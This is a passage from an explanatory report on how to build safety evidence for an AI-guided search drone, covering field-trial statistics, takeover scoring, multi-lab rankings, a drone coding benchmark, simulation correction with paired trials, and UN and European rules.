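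Fixing a fault creates a new version with no flight record. If a team flies 48 times a day and releases a new version every ten flying days, no version completes more than 480 flights. Even 480 flights without a failure would rule out only failure rates above about 0.6%, six times the rate in the 1-in-1,000 claim. Adding up flights across versions assumes that no update introduced a fault, and the December crashes show how wrong that assumption can be.

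The safest approach is to fix faults in the early stages, then freeze the software and start counting. An urgent fix after that resets the count to zero. A team may be able to justify keeping the count by arguing that a change to, say, the package door can't affect altitude control, but someone outside the development team should check that argument.

#### The worst cases are too dangerous to stage

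Some hazards, such as an approaching airliner, are too dangerous to stage in a field test, and even milder tests can go wrong. The NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* (2025) covers a February 2025 test in Pendleton of the emergency landing function on Amazon's MK30 drone. Staff had placed a cart in the delivery area as an obstacle, and an employee deliberately flew another drone above the MK30. The test ended in a collision and substantial damage. In September 2024, according to FLYING, two of Amazon's drones collided during tests with a failed engine.

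Testers can make such encounters safer by separating the aircraft. A second drone could play the part of the crewed aeroplane while flying 50 m above the search drone, and software could subtract 50 m from the second drone's reported height. The search drone would then react as if the two were at the same level. This works only if the search drone detects traffic by radio, because a camera would show that the other aircraft is higher.

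### Scoring interventions

A nervous pilot takes over more often, which makes a drone look safer if the team ignores all takeovers and less safe if it counts them all as failures. Suppose a drone completes 2,995 flights without leaving its altitude band, but pilots take over on 12 of them. The team can rule out failure rates above 0.1% if none of those 12 flights would have left the band without the takeover, but only rates above about 0.65% if all of them would have.

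To narrow that range, the team can start the simulator from the drone's logged position, speed and commands at the moment of each takeover and continue the flight without the pilot. It should repeat this several times with slightly different winds. A takeover counts as a failure if any of these runs leaves the band. It also counts as a failure if it happened in conditions for which nobody has validated the simulator, because the team has no evidence that the drone would have recovered.

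Some takeovers have causes unrelated to the drone, such as a walker straying onto the site. The hours flown before the takeover still count towards the claim, but the flight doesn't count as a complete mission. The team should decide before the campaign which causes count as unrelated, or it will be tempted to excuse awkward failures.

Before they see the log, pilots should write down why they took over. It also helps if they don't know which software version is flying. A pilot who distrusts the new version may take over sooner, which would make it seem to need more help.

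### What to record

According to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a station in its drone tests typically has a pilot, a proctor and a videographer, so the pilot doesn't also have to keep the records. Pilots perform the same tasks in the same layout, which makes their results comparable, but only within that layout. NIST has developed more than fifty such test methods for robots on land, in the air and in water, and uses them in experiments with other laboratories.

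For the search drone, another team would need at least the following to repeat the trial:

- the exact versions of the flight software, decision model, prompt and settings, with the aircraft's serial number and repair history
- the wind at several heights, the temperature and the visibility, with the times of the measurements
- the drone's true height from a separate instrument, and a synchronised record of sensor readings, decisions, commands and takeovers
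- a map of the site with every obstacle and the time of the last check
- the rules for violations, takeovers and stopping, as they stood before the first flight
- every flight planned, including those cancelled, with the reason

The separate height instrument matters because witnesses' estimates are a poor substitute. The crane operator in Tolleson estimated that the drones hit at 150 to 165 feet. The first drone's last height reading, taken about 150 feet from the crane, was around 200 feet above the ground. An error of 35 to 50 feet (11 to 15 m) could easily change the finding on whether a drone had left its altitude band.

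An outsider can use the list of cancelled flights to judge how selective the team was about weather. If the team cancelled 40 flights, 35 of them on windy days, its results apply mainly to calm days.

### Trials in several laboratories

In RoboArena, evaluators at seven academic institutions each choose a task and arrange the objects themselves, without trying to copy one another's scenes. A central server then picks two policies at random without telling the evaluator which they are. The evaluator runs one after the other from closely matching starting positions, gives each a progress score from 0 to 100, says which was better and explains why.

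The comparisons combine into one ranking. In the standard Bradley–Terry model, each policy has a strength θ, and the chance that A beats B is

1/(1 + e^(−(θA − θB))).

Two policies of equal strength each have a 50% chance of winning a comparison, and a policy whose strength is higher by 1 has a 73% chance. RoboArena adds terms for the difficulty of each task, because a comparison on a task that is trivial for both policies gives little evidence about which is better.

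The project made 612 paired comparisons among seven policies. To check the resulting ranking, the evaluators also ran the other five policies on each comparison's task, for a total of 4,284 trials. The paired ranking matched the ranking from all the trials better than a conventional test did, which used 17 fixed tasks and 44 trials per policy. The paired ranking was already close after about 100 comparisons. Part of its advantage over the conventional test arose because the full set of trials used the same tasks and scenes as the comparisons, while the conventional test used others.

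Like any ranking, this one can't show how often a policy fails. When two policies had the same progress score, evaluators tended to prefer the one that acted more swiftly or confidently, which in a drone could mean passing closer to obstacles. The freedom to choose tasks also makes it hard to vary only one condition, such as the wind. Nobody has tested how well the method resists deliberately false ratings.

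Drone teams could still borrow the random assignment and blinding. Two versions of the search drone's software could fly the same grid one after the other, in a random order that the pilot doesn't know. Both would fly in similar wind, so the weather would be less likely to explain a difference in their results. Teams at several sites could repeat the test and count altitude violations instead of preferences.

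### From sub-tasks to a flight through an office

Anthropic and Andon Labs' *Project Pilot* combined tests in software with a physical flight. Anthropic develops the Claude models, and Andon Labs evaluates AI systems. The task was to fly a small four-rotor drone through an office, find a person from a reference photo and follow them. Andon Labs divided it into five sub-tasks and reproduced each in software as a benchmark called Drone-Bench:

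| Sub-task | What the model's code has to do |
|---|---|
| Reconstruct | Turn videos of the office into a 3D model and a flat map of obstacles |
| Localize | Work out where the drone is on the map from its camera view |
| Navigate | Plan a path between rooms and fly it, correcting for imprecise controls |
| Detect | Find the person in the video |
| Follow | Keep the person in view at a steady distance |

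The models write programs to control the drone rather than steering it themselves. *Should we be worried about how good AI is getting at coding*, a discussion of the benchmark, reports that its developers had tried letting models give commands such as "go forward 3 m". The drone moved too slowly to follow anyone, and the models were very bad at steering this way. Drone-Bench is therefore mainly a test of programming, and its results wouldn't apply directly to a language model that makes decisions during flight, as the search drone's does.

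Andon Labs' engineers set a baseline by writing their own solutions with the help of AI coding tools. A model passes a sub-task if it does at least as well as the baseline. Andon Labs tested 15 models from three developers and did not give Anthropic access to the benchmark. The best model, Claude Fable 5, passed every sub-task except Reconstruct, where the best result was about 47% of the baseline.

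Those results come from the best of several runs. Over ten runs, models reached the baseline at least once on four of the five sub-tasks, but Fable 5's average performance reached it on only three. Average performance was about six months behind the best runs. For safety, the average matters more than the best run, and the worst run matters even more. A model that reached the baseline in only 30% of runs would have a 97% chance of reaching it at least once in ten (1 − 0.7¹⁰).

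Andon Labs' own solutions completed the whole task on the physical drone, but Fable 5's did not. Although its code was better than the baseline at detecting and following the person, it couldn't fly the drone between rooms without help. Errors in its map made the drone estimate its position wrongly and plan bad routes, and in one flight the drone flew into a wall that it had misidentified as a doorway.

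The software tests had already shown that Reconstruct was weak, so the failure was no surprise. But the flight showed that a pass on Navigate didn't mean the drone could navigate with the map its own code had made. Teams that divide a mission into parts can check for this problem before take-off by running the parts together in simulation, with each part using the previous one's actual output.

The physical test took place at low speed in one office with few people. It showed one way the parts can fail together, but it was far too small to estimate how often a drone would hit a wall.

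## Combining the three into one safety argument

None of the three methods alone can support the search drone's altitude claim. Offline questions don't test the drone in flight, a simulator leaves out whatever nobody modelled, and a team can't fly often enough to see rare failures. Regulators judging such mixed evidence now often ask for a safety case. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's account of new United Nations (UN) rules for driverless cars, describes a safety case as a structured, evidence-based argument that a vehicle is safe enough to go on the market.

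### Matching each hazard to a test

A team can keep costs down by first testing for each hazard with the cheapest test that can reveal it, then checking a sample of the results with a more realistic test.

1. Write down what has to be present for the hazard to occur. Breaking a stated altitude limit takes only a bad decision, so a written question can reveal it. A late decision takes a slow onboard computer and an aircraft that keeps moving while it waits.

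2. Choose the cheapest test that contains all of those things. Then plant a known fault to make sure the test catches it. If the team adds 20 seconds to every decision and the simulated drone passes as easily as before, the simulator may be pausing its clock.

3. Run the test, fix the faults, and run it again with new cases.

4. Repeat a sample in the next test up, including some failures and a random selection of passes.

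5. If one of those passes fails in the more realistic test, find out why. Until the team has repaired the cheaper test, it can use that test to reject bad versions but not as evidence of safety.

6. Record what is still in doubt.

The table applies this to the search drone. The pass rules are examples, and a real operator would have to agree on the actual rules with the aviation authority.

| Hazard | First test | Pass rule | Check on a sample | Remaining doubt |
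|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Rule breach:** the policy picks an action that breaks a stated limit | New, private offline questions | No such choice in 600 questions | Simulated flights from the same situations | In flight, the altitude given to the policy may be wrong |
| **Wind drift:** gusts push the drone out of its altitude band | Closed-loop simulation | No flight leaves 35–145 m in 2,996 simulated hours | Paired real flights | Nobody has validated the simulator in crosswinds above 8 m/s |
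| **Positioning loss** | Simulation with drifting and missing satellite signals | The drone notices an error above 10 m and abandons the search in all 299 runs | Closed-site flights with the satellite receiver switched off | Interference near a real airport may look different |
| **Late decision** | Hardware-in-the-loop simulation | The drone stays within 35–145 m in all 299 runs that start near a limit | Decision times logged in flight | A hot computer that also processes camera images may be slower |
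| **Sensor fault in rain** | Bench test with false height readings | The motors keep running after every false reading | 59 landings in rain without a false landing signal | Heavier rain, or an error that nobody thought to inject |
| **Conflict with the safety pilot** | Simulation with pilot commands at random moments | The pilot gains control in all 299 runs at each stage of flight | Closed-site flights with automatically timed commands | A busy pilot may hesitate or misplace the throttle |

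If a system completes 600 test cases without failing, the result rules out a failure rate above 0.5% with 95% confidence. At the same confidence, 299 cases without a failure are enough to rule out a rate above 1%, and 59 are enough for 5%.

Only one of the six hazards starts with an offline test. The rain hazard needs two physical tests because it involves two separate uncertainties. A bench test can measure how the software reacts to a false height reading, and a test in real rain is the only way to measure how often the sensor produces one.

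Passing every row still wouldn't prove the altitude claim, because the excursion rates from different hazards add up. If five hazards can each take the drone out of its band, and separate tests show that each does so less than once per 1,000 hours, the total could be almost five excursions per 1,000 hours, when the claim allows less than one. If the allowance were divided equally, each hazard would need its own 14,979 hours of testing without an excursion to show a rate below 0.2 per 1,000 hours.

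Simulating the hazards together takes fewer simulated hours than testing them separately. Gusts, positioning errors and slow decisions should each be as common in the simulation as in real operation. Then 2,996 hours without an excursion cover all the causes that the simulator includes, as well as combinations that the separate tests would miss, such as a late decision during a gust. The separate tests are still better for finding faults.

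### Correcting a simulated rate with paired trials

Paired trials can do more than check the simulator. They can also correct its results. The estimate of the real success rate is

(1/N) × Σ f(j) + (1/n) × Σ (Y(i) − f(i)).

The first sum covers N simulated runs, where f(j) is 1 if run j succeeds and 0 if it fails. The second covers n paired trials, where Y(i) is the real result and f(i) the simulated one. The first term is precise but may be wrong, because the simulator may be too easy or too hard. The second term measures that error. Statisticians call this technique prediction-powered inference.

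For example, a team simulates 1,000 searches for a lost hiker, and the drone finds the hiker in 800. The team then picks 50 more missions at random from the same conditions and runs each one both ways:

| | Real search succeeds | Real search fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Simulated search succeeds** | 34 | 6 |
| **Simulated search fails** | 2 | 8 |

The mean difference is (2 − 6)/50, or −8 points, so the estimate is 80% − 8% = 72%.

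The real flights alone also give 72% (36 out of 50), but with a larger standard error:

√(0.72 × 0.28/50) = 0.063, or 6.3 points.

For the combined estimate, the variance of the differences is 8/50 − 0.08² = 0.1536, and the standard error is

√(0.1536/50 + 0.8 × 0.2/1,000) = 0.057, or 5.7 points.

Real flights alone would need about 62 trials to reach the same precision, so the simulated runs were worth about 12 flights.

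The improvement comes from correcting for luck in the choice of missions. If the 50 missions had happened to be easy, the drone might have succeeded in 45 of them in simulation and 41 in reality. The estimate from the real flights alone would then have been 82%. The combined estimate would still be 72%, because the difference between simulation and reality is still −8 points and the 1,000 other runs show that a typical mission is harder.

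#### When the gain vanishes

Running more simulations soon stops helping. Even a million runs would reduce the standard error only to about 5.5 points, because the remaining uncertainty comes from the 50 pairs.

The gain also disappears quickly as the simulator gets worse. With ten disagreements (seven one way and three the other) instead of eight, the estimate would still be 72%, but its standard error would be 6.3 points, the same as for the real flights alone. With more than ten, the team would do better to ignore the simulator. In general, the method helps only if the differences between paired simulated and real results vary less than the real results do. If simulated and real results are equally variable, their correlation across the pairs has to be above 0.5.

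This correlation concerns a single policy, unlike those researchers use to compare simulators, and the simulator has to predict which of the policy's missions will succeed.

#### Savings measured on a robot arm

Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, measured the gain on a robot arm that picked up objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and put them on a plate or in a box. Each result in the table uses 60 paired trials and a 90% confidence interval. The saving is the share of physical trials the method made unnecessary.

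| Policy and test | Correlation between paired results | Saving in physical trials |
|---|---|---|
| Policy trained only to put a tomato on a plate, tested on other objects | 0.72 | Over 25% |
| π0, a general robot policy, with four starting positions | 0.59 | Over 20% |
| π0 with three of those positions | About −0.05 | None |

For the first policy, 700 extra simulated trials narrowed the interval from 18.7 to 16 points. For π0 with four starting positions, about 500 gave nearly all the benefit.

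The two rows for π0 differ only in whether they include the hardest starting position. The simulator correctly predicted that this position was difficult, but it couldn't predict the small variations among the three easier ones. A drone simulator could have the same limitation. It might correctly predict more failures in strong gusts, which would help with a mix of calm and windy flights, but be unable to predict which of the calm flights will fail.

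To improve the agreement between real and simulated trials, Badithela and colleagues used the same random seed for both and, for each real trial, averaged 20 simulated runs from slightly different starting points. A drone team could likewise average several simulated flights with slightly different gusts for each real flight, without any extra flying time.

The confidence intervals assume that the paired trials and the extra simulated trials come from the same population, which was only roughly true in the experiment. The pairs used about 120 objects that the researchers had gathered, while the extra trials used 3D models from a public collection. The researchers removed models with no real counterpart, such as plates. Similarly, if a drone team flew its pairs at one airport and took the simulated winds from another, the result could be biased however many flights the team simulated.

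### Returning field findings to the cheaper tests

When a field test or commercial flight reveals a new problem, the team should add it to the offline benchmarks and simulations, so that later versions are tested on it before they fly. One example is the crane in Tolleson, which workers raised between two obstacle scans.

The team would first rebuild the flight in the simulator and check that the simulated drone also hits the crane. It would then vary the crane's height, its position and the moment it appears to find out how much warning the drone needs. Finally, a pilot could turn the case into an offline question about whether the drone should carry on, change its route or ask for a new scan, given that the last scan was almost three hours ago and the route passes a building site.

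Adding questions makes new scores hard to compare with older ones, so it is best to keep a frozen set for comparing versions and a growing set for known problems. If the team includes the new simulator scenarios in a failure rate, it has to weight them like any other condition that occurs more often in testing than in real use.

### Retesting after an update

A software update reopens every result that depends on the part that changed.

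| What changed | What to repeat first |
|---|---|
| Decision model, prompt or numerical precision | Offline questions, decision times on the onboard computer, simulated flights |
| Height measurement or landing software | Bench tests with false readings, simulated landings, landings on a closed site |
| Autopilot version | Pilot takeovers at each stage of flight, simulated flights, a sample of paired flights |
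| Simulator | Paired flights, then any failure rate that came from the simulator |

The second row would have mattered most for the two Amazon drones that cut their motors in mid-air after an update. An offline decision benchmark would probably have given the same score before and after that update, because its questions include the altitude and don't involve lidar.

For simulated evidence, the easiest check is to run the old and new versions on the same flights with the same random seeds. If the verdict stays the same on 2,995 randomly chosen flights, the team can be 95% confident that the update changes the verdict on fewer than one flight in 1,000. Where verdicts do change, the team should first rerun both versions to rule out flaky results. This comparison can't reveal new faults in anything the simulator doesn't model.

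### What monitoring after release adds

Monitoring supplies far more flying time than any test campaign. If 100 search drones each fly two hours a day, they complete 73,000 hours in a year. A year without an excursion would rule out rates above about one per 24,000 hours, a limit 24 times stricter than the altitude claim requires. These hours also include the weather, sites and tired pilots that a test team might have avoided. But monitoring only finds a fault after it has exposed people to danger, so it can't justify the release.

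The team needs to decide in advance how many excursions would ground the fleet. If the true rate were one per 1,000 hours, the highest rate the claim allows, the chance of four or more in the first 1,000 hours would be about 2%. Four would therefore be a good reason to ground the fleet, although a single excursion should be enough if its cause is serious.

As in simulation, the team should report the hours flown along with any violations. Consumer Reports (2026), a US consumer organisation, made the same argument about cars in its comments on the draft UN rules. It wants companies to report the miles driven under automated control. For each crash, it also wants them to report whether the car had left its approved operating conditions, whether a system had failed, and whether someone was helping remotely. All of these have equivalents for drones.

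### How current rules divide the evidence

#### The UN rules for automated driving

The UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations approved its rules for fully automated driving on 24 June 2026. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), a system has to perform at least as well as a competent human driver. Manufacturers need an audited safety management system and evidence from simulation, test tracks and real roads. They also need continuous monitoring after release, and vehicles have to record safety data.

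Depending on the country, an approval authority or a designated assessor then reviews the safety case. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), regulators also audit whether the manufacturer's scenarios cover reasonably foreseeable conditions. That audit could catch a weakness that running the tests would not reveal, such as a set of simulated flights that never includes a crane.

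The rules exist in two legal forms, and their status differs:

- **The Global Technical Regulation** is complete. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a record of the forum's documents and meetings, lists 12 votes in favour, including those of the United States, China and the European Union, and three abstentions. It doesn't apply to anyone automatically. As NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), from the US road safety regulator, explains, each country has to bring it into national law or give written notice of why it can't.

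- **The UN Regulation**, provisionally number 185, was not yet in force in early October 2026. A notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object. The regulation takes effect at the end of that period unless more than a fifth of them do, so late January 2027 is the earliest date. UN News had expected the rules to take effect about a month after the vote.

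Guidance on applying both was also unfinished in mid-2026. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) lists a draft that the working group planned to revise for its September meeting.

#### Checks on the simulator

Under the UN rules, a manufacturer can rely on a simulator only if the simulator meets credibility criteria. The European Union's approval rules for automated driving, available on EUR-Lex, also include criteria for judging results from "virtual toolchains" (simulators and the programs connected to them).

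Earlier UN guidelines on testing automated driving list five properties to check in a simulator, which also apply to drones. Capability is what the simulator can represent, such as gusts or other aircraft. Accuracy is how closely it matches real measurements, which paired flights can show. Correctness is whether its code and data are free of errors. Usability includes the training of the people who run it. Fitness for purpose is whether it suits the claim in question, so a simulator that predicts altitude well may still be unfit for testing geofences.

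#### SORA for drones

The European method for drones is the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), which an international group of aviation authorities developed. EASA's *Annex to ED Decision 2025/018/R* (2025) describes it as a way to make the evidence proportionate to the risk. The operator rates the risk to people on the ground and the risk of meeting other aircraft, and the two ratings together give one of six levels. Higher levels require stronger safety measures and more evidence that they work. For the search drone near an airport, the risk of meeting other aircraft could easily determine the level, even over empty fields.

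SORA assesses a planned operation rather than a driving system, as the UN rules do, so two operators with the same drone may need very different evidence. SORA also accepts simulation for some purposes. At the medium grade of assurance, for example, an operator can prove its emergency procedures through flight tests or in a simulator that it has shown to be valid for the purpose.

EASA adopted version 2.5 of SORA in September 2025, but its *ED Decision 2025/018/R* (2025) left the material for version 2.0 in force. National authorities can set their own transition periods. According to Civil Aviation Authority Norway's *Overgang til SORA 2.5* (2025), Norway accepted new applications under version 2.0 until 31 March 2026. Norwegian permits last two years, so some operators may still be flying under version 2.0 in 2028.

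### How much physical testing can simulation replace?

Regulators have long expected simulation to account for most car testing. *Certification of AVs* (Balcombe, 2020) described a plan to run most test scenarios in simulation and validate the results by comparison. The case for simulation is strong where physical tests are slow or dangerous, such as those involving an approaching airliner.

Simulation may also take over part of the authorities' checking. GlobalAutoRegs lists a European Commission proposal from April 2026 to clarify that an assessor's confirmatory tests can be virtual, as long as they stay within what the simulator can do. But if the assessor uses the manufacturer's simulator, one modelling error can affect both the manufacturer's safety claim and the assessor's check of it. Consumer Reports wants independent assessment for a similar reason, warning that a safety case could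 otherwise become a paperwork exercise in which the manufacturer alone decides whether its system is safe enough.

The evidence supports replacing only some physical tests with simulation. A saving of 20% to 25% is useful, but it leaves most of the physical trials in place. Simulators also differ widely in how well their results match physical ones. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) tested five robot-arm policies in three simulators and in 1,115 physical trials. The simulators' average rank correlations with the physical results were 0.40, 0.575 and 0.70, all uncertain because there were only five policies.

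In that study, unfamiliar objects harmed the policies most on the physical arm, followed by layout changes, but one of the simulators made layout changes look by far the worst. A drone team with a simulator like that could spend its limited flying time on the wrong hazard. Briefly training the policies on data from the best simulator raised that simulator's correlation from 0.70 to 0.875, but a team that did this would have to explain in its safety case why results from the retrained policy apply to the one that flies.

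The arithmetic is even less favourable for rare failures. The real drone can leave its altitude band on a flight where the simulator predicts it, or on one where the simulator doesn't. Simulated runs can measure how often predicted excursions happen, but only real flights can put an upper limit on how often the simulator misses one. To show with 95% confidence that missed excursions happen less than once per 1,000 hours, the team would need 5,992 half-hour paired flights without one, the same number of real flights it would need with no simulator.

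A team can reduce that number only by making an assumption. It could measure how far the simulated and real heights differ on each paired flight, which is more informative than whether both passed, and assume that the differences follow a bell curve. If the standard deviation is 1 m, an error of more than 5 m would then occur about once in 1.7 million flights. But a few dozen pairs can't show that the curve holds so far from its centre, and faults don't have to follow it. The Amazon drones, for example, registered a landing while they were still more than 50 m up.

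The bell curve is easier to defend for wind than for a sensor fault or a new software version, because the physics of wind is well understood and the team has paired flights in similar conditions. The safety case should therefore state, for each hazard, which flights the simulator has replaced and what assumption justified replacing them, so that the authority can ask for the flights if it rejects the assumption.
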